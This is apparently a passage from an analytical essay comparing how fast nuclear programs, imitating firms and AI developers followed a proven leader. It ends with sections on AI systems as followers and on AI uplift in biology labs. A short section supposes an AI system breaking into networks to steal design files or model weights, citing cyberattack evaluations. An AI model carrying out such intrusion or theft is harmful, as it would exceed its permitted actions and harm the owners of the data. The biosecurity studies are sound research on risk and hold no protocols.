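All five countries in the hydrogen bomb comparison succeeded, and all had built fission bombs first. Latecomers did worse in a larger sample that includes failures. Hymans (2012), in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, counted 17 countries whose leaders decided to build a fission bomb. The seven that started before 1970 all succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, three had succeeded by the time he wrote, taking about 17 years on average.

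Hymans, a political scientist, measures from the decision to build to the first successful test, or to the first usable weapon if the country didn't test. His figures are therefore development times, not lags. The table gives his times for the ten later programs.

| Country | Start | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | Gave up | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Gave up | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Succeeded | 18 |
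| South Africa | 1974 | Succeeded | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Gave up | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Gave up | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Succeeded | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Gave up | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Unresolved | 26 so far |
| Syria | 2001 | Gave up | 6 |

The average of 17 years comes from only three countries, which took 5, 18 and 29 years, so it is a poor guide to how long the next program would take. South Africa was faster than Britain. North Korea's time would be 26 years if Hymans counted its 2006 test, which he considers a failure.

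The fall in the success rate is better evidence, although the perfect early record depends partly on which countries are counted. Hymans leaves out Germany, Switzerland and Sweden because he thinks they never fully committed to a bomb. Jo and Gartzke count a Swedish program. Adding Sweden would make the early record seven out of eight, still far better than the later three out of ten. Hymans reports that other lists show the same trends.

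Many experts expected the opposite. Hymans cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who predicted in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to produce a bomb. In 2009 two veterans of the American nuclear program, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, wrote that any well-industrialized society could have one in less than three years, but by Hymans's count no country has ever done it that quickly.

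### Why the later programs did worse

Hymans blames management for the difficulties of later nuclear weapons programs. In his 2013 essay *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, he argues that the American, Soviet, British and French programs worked well because their scientists and engineers controlled their own work. Most later programs belonged to states where a strong ruler could interfere in technical decisions and few institutions stood in his way. Such a ruler tends to promote loyal people over competent ones, and the more he wants the bomb, the more he interferes.

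His main example is Iraq. Its scientists were enthusiastic after Israel bombed the country's unfinished reactor in 1981, but Saddam Hussein's government wore down their morale with years of distrust and bullying. The program spent about a billion dollars in nearly a decade and made only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. When American bombing began in 1991, the government made its leading nuclear staff stay inside their buildings as human shields.

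The Soviet program under Beria suggests that a government can frighten its scientists and still let them make most of the technical decisions.

China is a harder case for the theory, which predicts that a government like Mao's would fail. Hymans argues that Nie Rongzhen protected the scientists from it. The program finished three years ahead of its original target, and Hymans thinks a merely competent manager would not have finished before the Cultural Revolution began in 1966. He may be right about Nie, but if a badly governed country that succeeds quickly must have had an exceptional manager, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. A Carnegie Endowment review (2013) makes the related point that the book shows good management matters but sets out to prove something far more ambitious.

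One rival explanation is export controls, which governments that sold nuclear equipment began to impose on sensitive items in the mid-1970s, just as the later programs were getting under way. Kim (2018) argues in *Curbing Nuclear Latency* that help with civil nuclear power tended to lead to weapons only in the first half of the nuclear era, before these controls. Hymans replies that inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, and that Western intelligence services missed Iraq's huge program until after the Gulf War.

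That shows Iraq could hide its program, but controls may still have slowed it by forcing it to buy in secret. Hymans himself says that Iraq came to depend on unreliable foreign suppliers who exploited it, and a government that could have bought openly from Siemens or General Electric would not have needed them. Controls can't explain everything, though, since Kemp found that several countries built simple centrifuges with public information and ordinary tools.

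Some of the later governments may also have wanted the bomb less. Hymans tries to rule this out by counting only countries whose leaders had given a clear order, and he points out that early leaders wavered too. Several French prime ministers tried to ignore the decision of December 1954, and France still had a bomb within six years. But he counts every country that gave up as having failed, although some may have changed their minds. Montgomery puts Brazil among the countries that lacked a clear reason to continue and suggests that Libya may have wanted its program partly as a bargaining chip. If so, Libya's 33 years are weak evidence of how long a determined country would need.

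The countries that succeeded had lower average incomes per head when they started than those that failed, so poverty doesn't seem to explain the failures. But income may be the wrong measure. Oil made Libya and Iraq richer without giving them many factories or engineers, and Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, finds that countries above a certain level of industrial development were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

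Most of these explanations suggest that the countries that tried later were weaker or less determined, or faced more outside pressure. The countries with the strongest industry and the greatest wish for a bomb tended to build one early, and many other capable countries, such as Sweden, decided against it. Later countries also faced threats that earlier ones had not. Israel's bombing of Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, for instance, had no counterpart in the 1950s. The lower success rate is therefore compatible with a benefit from knowing that the bomb works, because the later countries might have done even worse without that knowledge.

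At least once, proof that a technology works prompted a country to start developing it but did little else to help. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, ordered his generals to build a bomb. Yugoslavia had already done some nuclear research, but the project never produced a bomb.

### Does foreign help speed up a program?

Kroenig, another political scientist, studied whether help from abroad makes a country more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. By his count, nine countries did so between 1945 and 2000. Three of them, Israel, China and Pakistan, had received what he calls sensitive assistance, such as a bomb design, fissile material or a plant to make it.

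He gives four reasons why such help should work. The recipient can start from a proven design, save money and learn from experienced people. In Pakistan, for example, Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant they had helped with was fully working. The recipient may also progress so quickly that other governments have no time to stop it.

Kroenig's clearest comparison is between Israel and Egypt. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a plant to extract plutonium, gave it a bomb design, trained its scientists and let Israelis watch French tests. Kroenig dates Israel's first weapon to 1967. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for help, but both refused, and it never built a bomb.

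The comparison supports Kroenig's argument, but Israel and Egypt differed in much besides foreign help, including the strength of their science. In his statistical analysis, which controls for industrial capacity, outside threats and other influences, countries that received help were still more likely to get the bomb. But suppliers may have chosen countries that already looked likely to succeed. His study also measures whether a country acquired the bomb, not how long it took.

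Montgomery thinks that help can slow a program, as the stolen centrifuge plans seem to have slowed Pakistan's. He cites a count of at least fourteen sensitive transfers between 1958 and 2002 and judges that they had limited success. In a 2013 chapter, "Stop Helping Me", he found that countries that succeeded without help took less time than those that received it. He thinks this is because outside help can keep a country from developing the tacit knowledge it needs.

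A review of *The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security* in Strategic Studies Quarterly objects that Montgomery treated the Soviet Union, Britain and France as having had no help, despite Soviet espionage and the wartime work of British and French scientists.

By Hymans's times, the three countries that Kroenig lists as having had help, Israel, China and Pakistan, took 14 years on average, and the other six took 5.7. If the Soviet Union, Britain and France are also counted as having had help, that group's average falls to 9.7 years. The group without help, now only the United States, India and South Africa, averages six. The gap shrinks from more than eight years to less than four, but the countries with help are still slower.

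This doesn't show that the help slowed them. Pakistan had been working for about nine years before most of the Chinese help arrived, so that help can't explain the first half of its 18 years. Montgomery also notes that the countries that seek help are often the ones least able to use it. Kroenig and Montgomery could then both be right, if a weak country with help is more likely to succeed than a weak country without it but still slower than a strong country on its own. Helping a weak country can also go wrong, as it did with Khan's customers.

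### Imitation in industry

Companies offer a fairer test than countries, because a firm that copies a product often has much the same factories and staff as the firm that invented it. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) was the first study to measure the cost and duration of imitation. It used data on 48 new products from large chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating company estimated how much money and time a competitor would need.

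On average, imitation took about 70 percent of the time the original had taken and cost about 65 percent as much. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, measures imitation time from the start of the imitator's own applied research to the day its product goes on sale. This is development time, as in the bomb programs. The costs include building factories and starting to sell the product, which an imitator has to do for itself however much it has learned from the original. That is probably one reason the saving was not larger.

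Imitation times varied widely around the averages. About half of the products took either less than 40 percent as long to imitate as to develop, or longer to imitate than to develop. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to develop. These copies were no better than the originals. They often cost so much because the innovator had more skill in the field, which it had gained by making similar products and which its patents didn't disclose.

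Mansfield's innovators all brought a product to market, so their times don't include the failed work that a follower is spared, such as the years other firms spent on products that never worked.

By the same measure, the four countries that followed the United States to the fission bomb took between 107 percent (the Soviet Union) and 260 percent (China) of the American time. The Soviet copy of the B-29 took 92 percent of the original time to its first flight. All five figures are higher than Mansfield's average, but his imitators were companies in advanced American industries, copying products that they could legally buy. The countries had to build much of the industry as well as the product. A follower that starts about as well equipped as the leader may be able to save roughly 30 percent of the time, but a weaker follower can easily use up that saving in catching up.

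Patents often did little to slow imitators. Competitors imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. The companies thought that patents had delayed competitors by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 percent. They also estimated that patenting two of their unpatented products would have made them quicker and cheaper to copy. Competitors could buy those two products and knew that they worked, but they lacked essential information that the innovator had kept secret and that a patent would have forced it to publish in part.

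### Races that look like imitation

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry*, found that the average time before competitors entered the market for a new product fell from about 33 years around 1900 to about three years for products introduced in the decades before 1986. This does not necessarily mean that copying has become ten times as fast.

A short lag between the leader's success and a follower's can have a cause other than faster development. Suppose two companies each need ten years to develop the same product, and one starts in 1980 and the other in 1982. The first company's product goes on sale in 1990 and the second's in 1992. The lag is two years, although the second company took just as long and learned nothing from the first company's success. In the formula for the lag, the time from the leader's success to the follower's decision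 is minus eight years, because the follower decided eight years before the leader succeeded.

DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, studied drugs that came second or later in their class, meaning a group of drugs that act on the body in the same way. They found that most of these drugs were already in clinical trials when regulators approved the first one in the class. Their makers had been racing the leader, and some lost by only a year or two. Critics often call these "me-too" drugs and assume instead that their makers waited for somebody else's success and copied it.

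Companies in such a race can still learn from each other. A drug's early trial results may become public years before regulators approve it, and competitors can learn from a good result that this way of treating the disease can work. In that case, the approval date is too late to use as the date of proof. Lags don't show when a follower began, when it first had good evidence that the leader was succeeding, or what it did differently afterward, all of which are needed to measure what it gained.

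Part of the fall from 33 years to three could therefore come from more companies working on the same problems at once. Leaders also pass on more of their new technology to their own subsidiaries abroad, which is not imitation. Mansfield reports that 75 percent of the technologies that American multinationals sent to subsidiaries in developed countries between 1969 and 1978 were less than five years old, compared with about 27 percent in the 1960s.

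The same question applies to a table in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. To judge how long a lead the first project to build a superintelligent machine might have, he lists the years in which various countries first had strategic technologies, including the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, satellites and human spaceflight. The next table covers these four technologies and shows whether the second country had already started when the first succeeded.

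| Technology | First | Second | Lag | Had the second country already started? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | Only a small laboratory |
| Hydrogen bomb, any design | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months | Yes, on a different design |
| Hydrogen bomb, two-stage | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years 1 month | Not on this design |
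| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | Yes, it had announced one in 1955 |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months | Yes, it had chosen astronauts in 1959 |

The three lags of less than a year all belong to countries that had already started. They serve Bostrom's purpose of showing how narrow a leader's margin can be when two rivals are pursuing the same goal, but they can't show how quickly a country could follow if it began only after seeing the leader succeed. The two longer lags come closer to measuring this, and both are more than three years, even though the Soviet Union spent heavily and used espionage in the first of these.

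A team already racing the leader can also gain from the leader's success. The American government had assigned its satellite launch to a Navy team and let the Army's rocket engineers try only after the Soviet satellite Sputnik was in orbit. The Army launched the first American satellite less than three months after getting permission. Its engineers learned very little from Sputnik, since they already had most of the rocket, but the Soviet launch removed the political obstacle that had kept them from using it.

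China is a better example of a true follower. It put its first astronaut into orbit in October 2003, more than 42 years after the Soviet Union. Its government did not approve the program until 1992, about 31 years after the Soviet flight. The program then took eleven years, about three times as long as the American program had taken to put an astronaut into orbit, probably in part because China had no close rival to beat.

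## How quickly are AI capabilities reproduced once one developer has shown them?

AI developers usually match one another's capabilities within months, whereas China took decades to follow other countries into human spaceflight. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best language models, which are programs that write text and code, but keep the weights private. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights. Researchers can therefore measure how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

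Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that this lag averaged about three months between January 2023 and October 2025. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis for January to May 2026, the average was four months.

### How to measure a lag of a few months

Epoch combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in the period, Epoch takes the open model with the highest score so far and looks back for the last day when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that day, and Epoch averages it over all the days.

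The result depends heavily on how "significantly better" is defined. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculate them many times from random samples of the test results. They count an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. In April 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Under the 5 percent rule, a model that close can count as level. When the researchers required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

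Open models probably trail closed ones by closer to six months. The average gap in 2026 was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Epoch also warns that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, and that open models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers focus their training more on the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from the outside services that testers use to run Chinese models, since a badly run model scores lower than it should.

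The most recent figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different index and measures each open model's lag from the first public closed model with at least the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on its release.

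Lags in cyberattack skills seem to be longer. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for two Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best American models of February. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as an Anthropic model from November 2025. AISI's range of four to seven months for the lag comes from these two results.

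DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the leaders, so it trailed the leaders there by more than seven months. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. The institute cautions that its result doesn't predict when open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made unusually large jumps.

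That caution seems justified. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled leading American models on some important tests. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how fast an American lead can shrink. But when the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model together, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind. Amodei had an interest in making this claim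 because his company sells closed models, but his range has held up fairly well.

The table lists these figures, plus one from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* for a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photographs.

| Source | What it compares | Models from | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
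| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Cyberattack skills | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack skills | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyberattack skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

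### GPT-3 and GPT-4

All these measures work backward from the follower, so they don't show how long the first developer was the only one with a particular breakthrough. Earlier models are better evidence of that.

OpenAI described its large language model GPT-3 in May 2020. It published the model's size (175 billion weights) and a good deal about the training, but did not release the weights. Huawei and the Israeli company AI21 Labs announced models of about the same size within 15 months. Meta did not offer researchers the weights of a deliberate imitation, OPT-175B, until May 2022. It also published its engineers' logbook of crashes and restarts during training, which research papers usually leave out.

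OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing even its size, yet an open model matched it sooner than Meta had matched GPT-3. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, finds that Meta's Llama 3 405B matched GPT-4 after more than a year. The two models were released 16 months apart. Secrecy may have slowed the followers, but by 2023 many more companies were trying to catch up, with more money.

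Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind at release. It scored higher than GPT-4 on his index, so he counts from the later closed model that first reached its score, which the dates suggest was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 16 months are how long only companies that kept their weights private offered GPT-4's level of performance, while the 71 days are how far the best open model was behind the leaders at release. The second figure can be small even when each new capability takes a year to spread.

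### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program makes many attempts and whatever led to the successful ones is strengthened. It published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer, along with a few complete examples of the model's reasoning.

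OpenAI did not publish the model's size, its training data or the details of the learning procedure. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning behind each answer, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full version. The announcement was something like the Smyth Report of 1945, in that rivals learned which broad approach had worked but had to find the details themselves.

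DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025 with its weights and a paper on how it had made the model. Its researchers started from V3, a general model released in December. They gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers. A version trained only this way learned to reason at length, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. So for R1 they began with a small set of well-written examples and added further rounds of training afterward.

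DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed: training a second model to grade each step, and searching through possible solutions as a chess program does. OpenAI had published no such list. As in the example with five routes, knowing which routes fail shortens the search, so the next follower had a better start than DeepSeek did.

Estimates differ on how close R1 came to the best closed models. Raschka puts it 130 days behind at release. That is exactly the time since o1-preview came out, so on his index o1-preview was the first closed model to reach R1's level. In the WeirdML comparison, R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but did not fully catch up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that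 earn Anthropic its revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a model can come close to the leaders on tests before it is of much use to customers.

In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek's researchers published a paper on training a small model in mathematics by reinforcement learning, using the same procedure they later used for R1. Counting from that paper, R1 took about eleven months to develop, and its four-month lag behind o1-preview covers only the last part of that time. February may be too early a starting date, since the paper does not show that DeepSeek had decided to build a rival to o1. But DeepSeek had a preview of its reasoning model online by 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's release, which would have been very quick for a team new to the method.

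OpenAI and DeepSeek were partly in a race, like the developers of the first satellites. OpenAI's success probably still mattered, because it gave DeepSeek a reason to put more people and computing power into an approach it already knew. Outsiders can't tell how much later R1 would have come without OpenAI's success.

The shortest reported lag is also the least certain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats, in a footnote, a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic must already have had nearly all the pieces. Its first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview, so the public lag was about ten times the reported private one. OpenAI had probably finished its model some time before showing it, which would make the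 true lag longer than two weeks.

### Papers, staff and other models' answers

Proof that something works seems to help AI developers reproduce it, particularly when a rough description comes with it. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. Within about seven months, a small academic team that had worked on proteins for years built RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad design of DeepMind's model. The team published it on the same day that DeepMind published its full method. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on an accuracy scale where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and it may have used half the computing power.

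Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge that published papers leave out. Some have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as the French developer Mistral, but others move the opposite way, and the richest companies can pay more. Epoch estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China. The leaders also read the followers' papers. This evidence does not show that staff movement helps followers more than leaders, and Epoch does not estimate how much time it saves followers.

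AI followers can get help from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer can put millions of questions to a rival's model and train its own on the answers. The nuclear and aircraft programs had no real counterpart to this. Tupolev's engineers could measure the B-29's parts, but the aircraft did not come with instructions for building it.

DeepSeek showed how well smaller models can learn from a stronger one by using R1 to train them on about 800,000 examples, or some four billion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). On a hard high-school mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 percent. A model with 32 billion weights trained this way scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. On easier problems, even the smallest model kept most of R1's skill. The method therefore works best for followers that can already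 run a fairly large model and care about a narrow set of tasks.

American companies have accused Chinese ones of training on their models' outputs without permission. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers later told the referees of their paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though they accepted that the web pages in V3's training data would have included some AI-written text. Early in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models.

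MiniMax allegedly made at least ten million exchanges with Claude. Assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, Epoch AI calculates that these could have yielded 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what DeepSeek needed to pass on R1's skills to other models. Other evidence that developers train on competitors' outputs is indirect. Some people compare how often models use certain words, and conclude that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch doesn't know how much weight to give this, and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

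Distillation is unlikely to be the main explanation for R1. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so a rival could collect its answers but not the steps behind them. Developers also usually need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own to make a model reason well across many kinds of task. Distillation may better explain why some followers do well on public tests but worse elsewhere, since a model trained on another's answers tends to be good at whatever those answers covered. The Decoder suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's weak cyber results.

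A leader can also withdraw this kind of help by keeping its strongest model to itself or selling it only to customers it trusts, so that followers can't query the model.

### Computing power

Computing power limits AI followers roughly as fissile material limited the nuclear programs. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower use several times less computing power, but doubts that the reduction is as large as tenfold. Its estimates of the computing power used for R1 and o1 do differ by a factor of ten, though it calls the o1 figure a guess.

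Even a follower that knew a leader's whole method would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. In practice, followers don't know the whole method. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on the final training of their models, so they still have to do their own trial and error despite what they learn from the leaders.

Epoch suspects that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the difference in computing power has too. American export controls on chips may now widen both. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be growing. If he is right, followers would fall further behind for lack of chips, even with the same papers and the same access to rival models.

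### Why months instead of years

The bomb programs needed plants that had no other use at the time. AI chips are general-purpose, so a company that has trained one model can use the same chips for the next, even if it adopts a method a rival has just proved. DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had already bought a large stock of chips when it set up the company in 2023. DeepSeek reached R1 about a year and a half later, which is longer than its lag behind o1-preview but much shorter than any nuclear program.

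Software also costs almost nothing to copy. Soviet factories had to remake every part of the B-29, whereas a developer can download an open model in hours and it runs exactly as it did for its maker. Engineers can also test an idea on a small model in days, while bomb designers had to wait years for enough plutonium to test one design.

Recent advances have also come in smaller steps. Shayne Longpre, an MIT researcher, told Fast Company Middle East that much progress now comes after a model ships, when companies give it more reinforcement learning or more time to work on each answer. Followers can do the same with models they already have. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3, the model it built R1 from.

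These advantages belong to companies that already have chips, engineers and a good model of their own. A developer without them would have to acquire them first, and the published lags don't include that time. The lags may grow if the leaders' AI systems start to speed up the leaders' research, which Epoch AI thinks could happen within the next few years. Leaders can run more copies of better models than followers can, so their advantage could increase even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

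## Which of the followers' shortcuts could an AI system obtain?

The followers so far have been governments and companies whose own staff did the work. An AI system could also do most of this work, with or without close direction from a company, and it would be a follower too for any technology that already works somewhere. It could obtain some of the followers' advantages with almost no effort, because they consist of text. Others have been hard to pass on even between people.

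### Proof and published documents

Language models learn from their training data which technologies exist, so an AI system would know from the start that these technologies work. Heisenberg, by contrast, had to learn from a radio bulletin that an atomic bomb worked. But such proof helped past followers mainly by making it easier to get funding. An AI system's confidence in a project would count for little unless somebody funded the project or the system had its own money.

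An AI system's rivals would have the same proof and published papers. These can bring a follower closer to the leader, but not ahead of other followers. The Smyth Report, for example, was available to every nuclear program after 1945. A developer whose AI system reads faster might gain some time, but open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so few serious rivals would lack a similarly fast system for long.

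Fast reading also helps less when the documents don't contain the answer. An AI system could probably repeat the Chinese physicists' newspaper search for clues to the hydrogen bomb in an afternoon, but it would find as little as they did. Public documents contain little about failures, which developers have little reason to publish.

### Secrets

Stolen documents could create a lead over rivals, who may not have them. The UK AI Security Institute's tests on a simulated company network suggest that AI systems can already carry out at least part of a break-in. A weapons laboratory that keeps its design files off outside networks and closely monitors its staff and machines would be a harder target, and the tests don't show how often a model would succeed there.

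If an AI system did break in, the Soviet case suggests how much time the stolen files might save. Espionage probably saved the Soviet Union one to two years, with little of that on construction. Kurchatov could also send lists of questions to agents inside the American project, while an intruder on a server gets only what people wrote down. Khan's stolen centrifuge plans, for example, left out the reasons for the designers' choices.

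A follower that steals technical information also has to decide whether to trust it. Soviet physicists redid the work Fuchs had passed them because they couldn't be sure of him. An AI system could check a stolen calculation quickly, but checking a stolen measurement means measuring again. A defender who expected such thefts might also plant false files, which would do the most harm to a follower that skipped the checks to save time.

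An AI model's weights would be far more useful to a thief than most design files, because the weights are the finished product. They would also contain any skills the model has learned that nobody has written down, which drawings cannot convey.

### Written tests of laboratory skill

AI systems do well on written questions about practical laboratory work, which might suggest they already have much of an expert's tacit knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, asks how to troubleshoot laboratory work. According to a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the leading model answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, while virologists working within their own specialties scored 22.1 percent. On a newer test about human pathogens, 13 models scored between 48.3 and 61 percent, against 31 percent for human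 experts, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), whose own model scored highest.

Models have done worse on a similar kind of test. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI put serious errors into published laboratory procedures and asked its models how to fix the result. All the models scored below the 42 percent median of 19 scientists with doctorates, although the same models beat the average human score on virology questions. These results are from August 2025, and later models may have closed the gap.

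A written question, even a hard one, describes the problem clearly, but at the bench somebody first has to notice that something is wrong and describe it accurately. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* gives a similar reason for the test of 100 routine laboratory tasks that the company introduced in November 2026. Everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from charts that scientists selected for their papers may miss.

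### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI advice helps people do the physical work. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The tasks together modeled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and no one taught the participants how to do them.

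Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculated that, at the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

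Other results were somewhat better for AI. People with AI help got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI help made success less likely, to 2.62.

AI seemed to help most with growing cells. About 69 percent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and they finished about six days sooner. The researchers had expected this task to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the people without AI taught themselves. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful source. Videos show how to hold the equipment, which is hard to explain in text.

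Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, argues that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship, not by reading the entire internet. The low completion rates seem to support her, but the cell-growing result doesn't. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, object that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and how to follow a whole procedure in weeks or months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

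### Wrong advice

The trial's results also depended on the quality of the AI advice. In a study by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. They looked at a task that required participants to choose the right materials and method, which they could do at a computer, and then do the work by hand.

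In the original count, 56 people with AI help requested the right materials and 12 finished the task, a success rate of 21 percent for the work by hand. But many of the 56 requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41 percent, so lack of hand skill explains fewer of the failures than it first seemed. The AI models often gave wrong advice, and the 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

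The 41 percent may be too high for the whole group, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Mak also co-wrote the essay that had called the tacit knowledge barrier a myth nine days earlier. But the main finding is easy to check against the notebooks, and it shows that an AI system can have the relevant documents and still give bad advice. Better models should therefore help beginners more than the 2025 models did. How much more depends on whether the hand work then becomes the main obstacle, and only a new trial could measure that.

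AI help has made a bigger difference in work done entirely on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of eight sets of digital biology tasks, in which beginners with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet.

### Laboratories that AI runs

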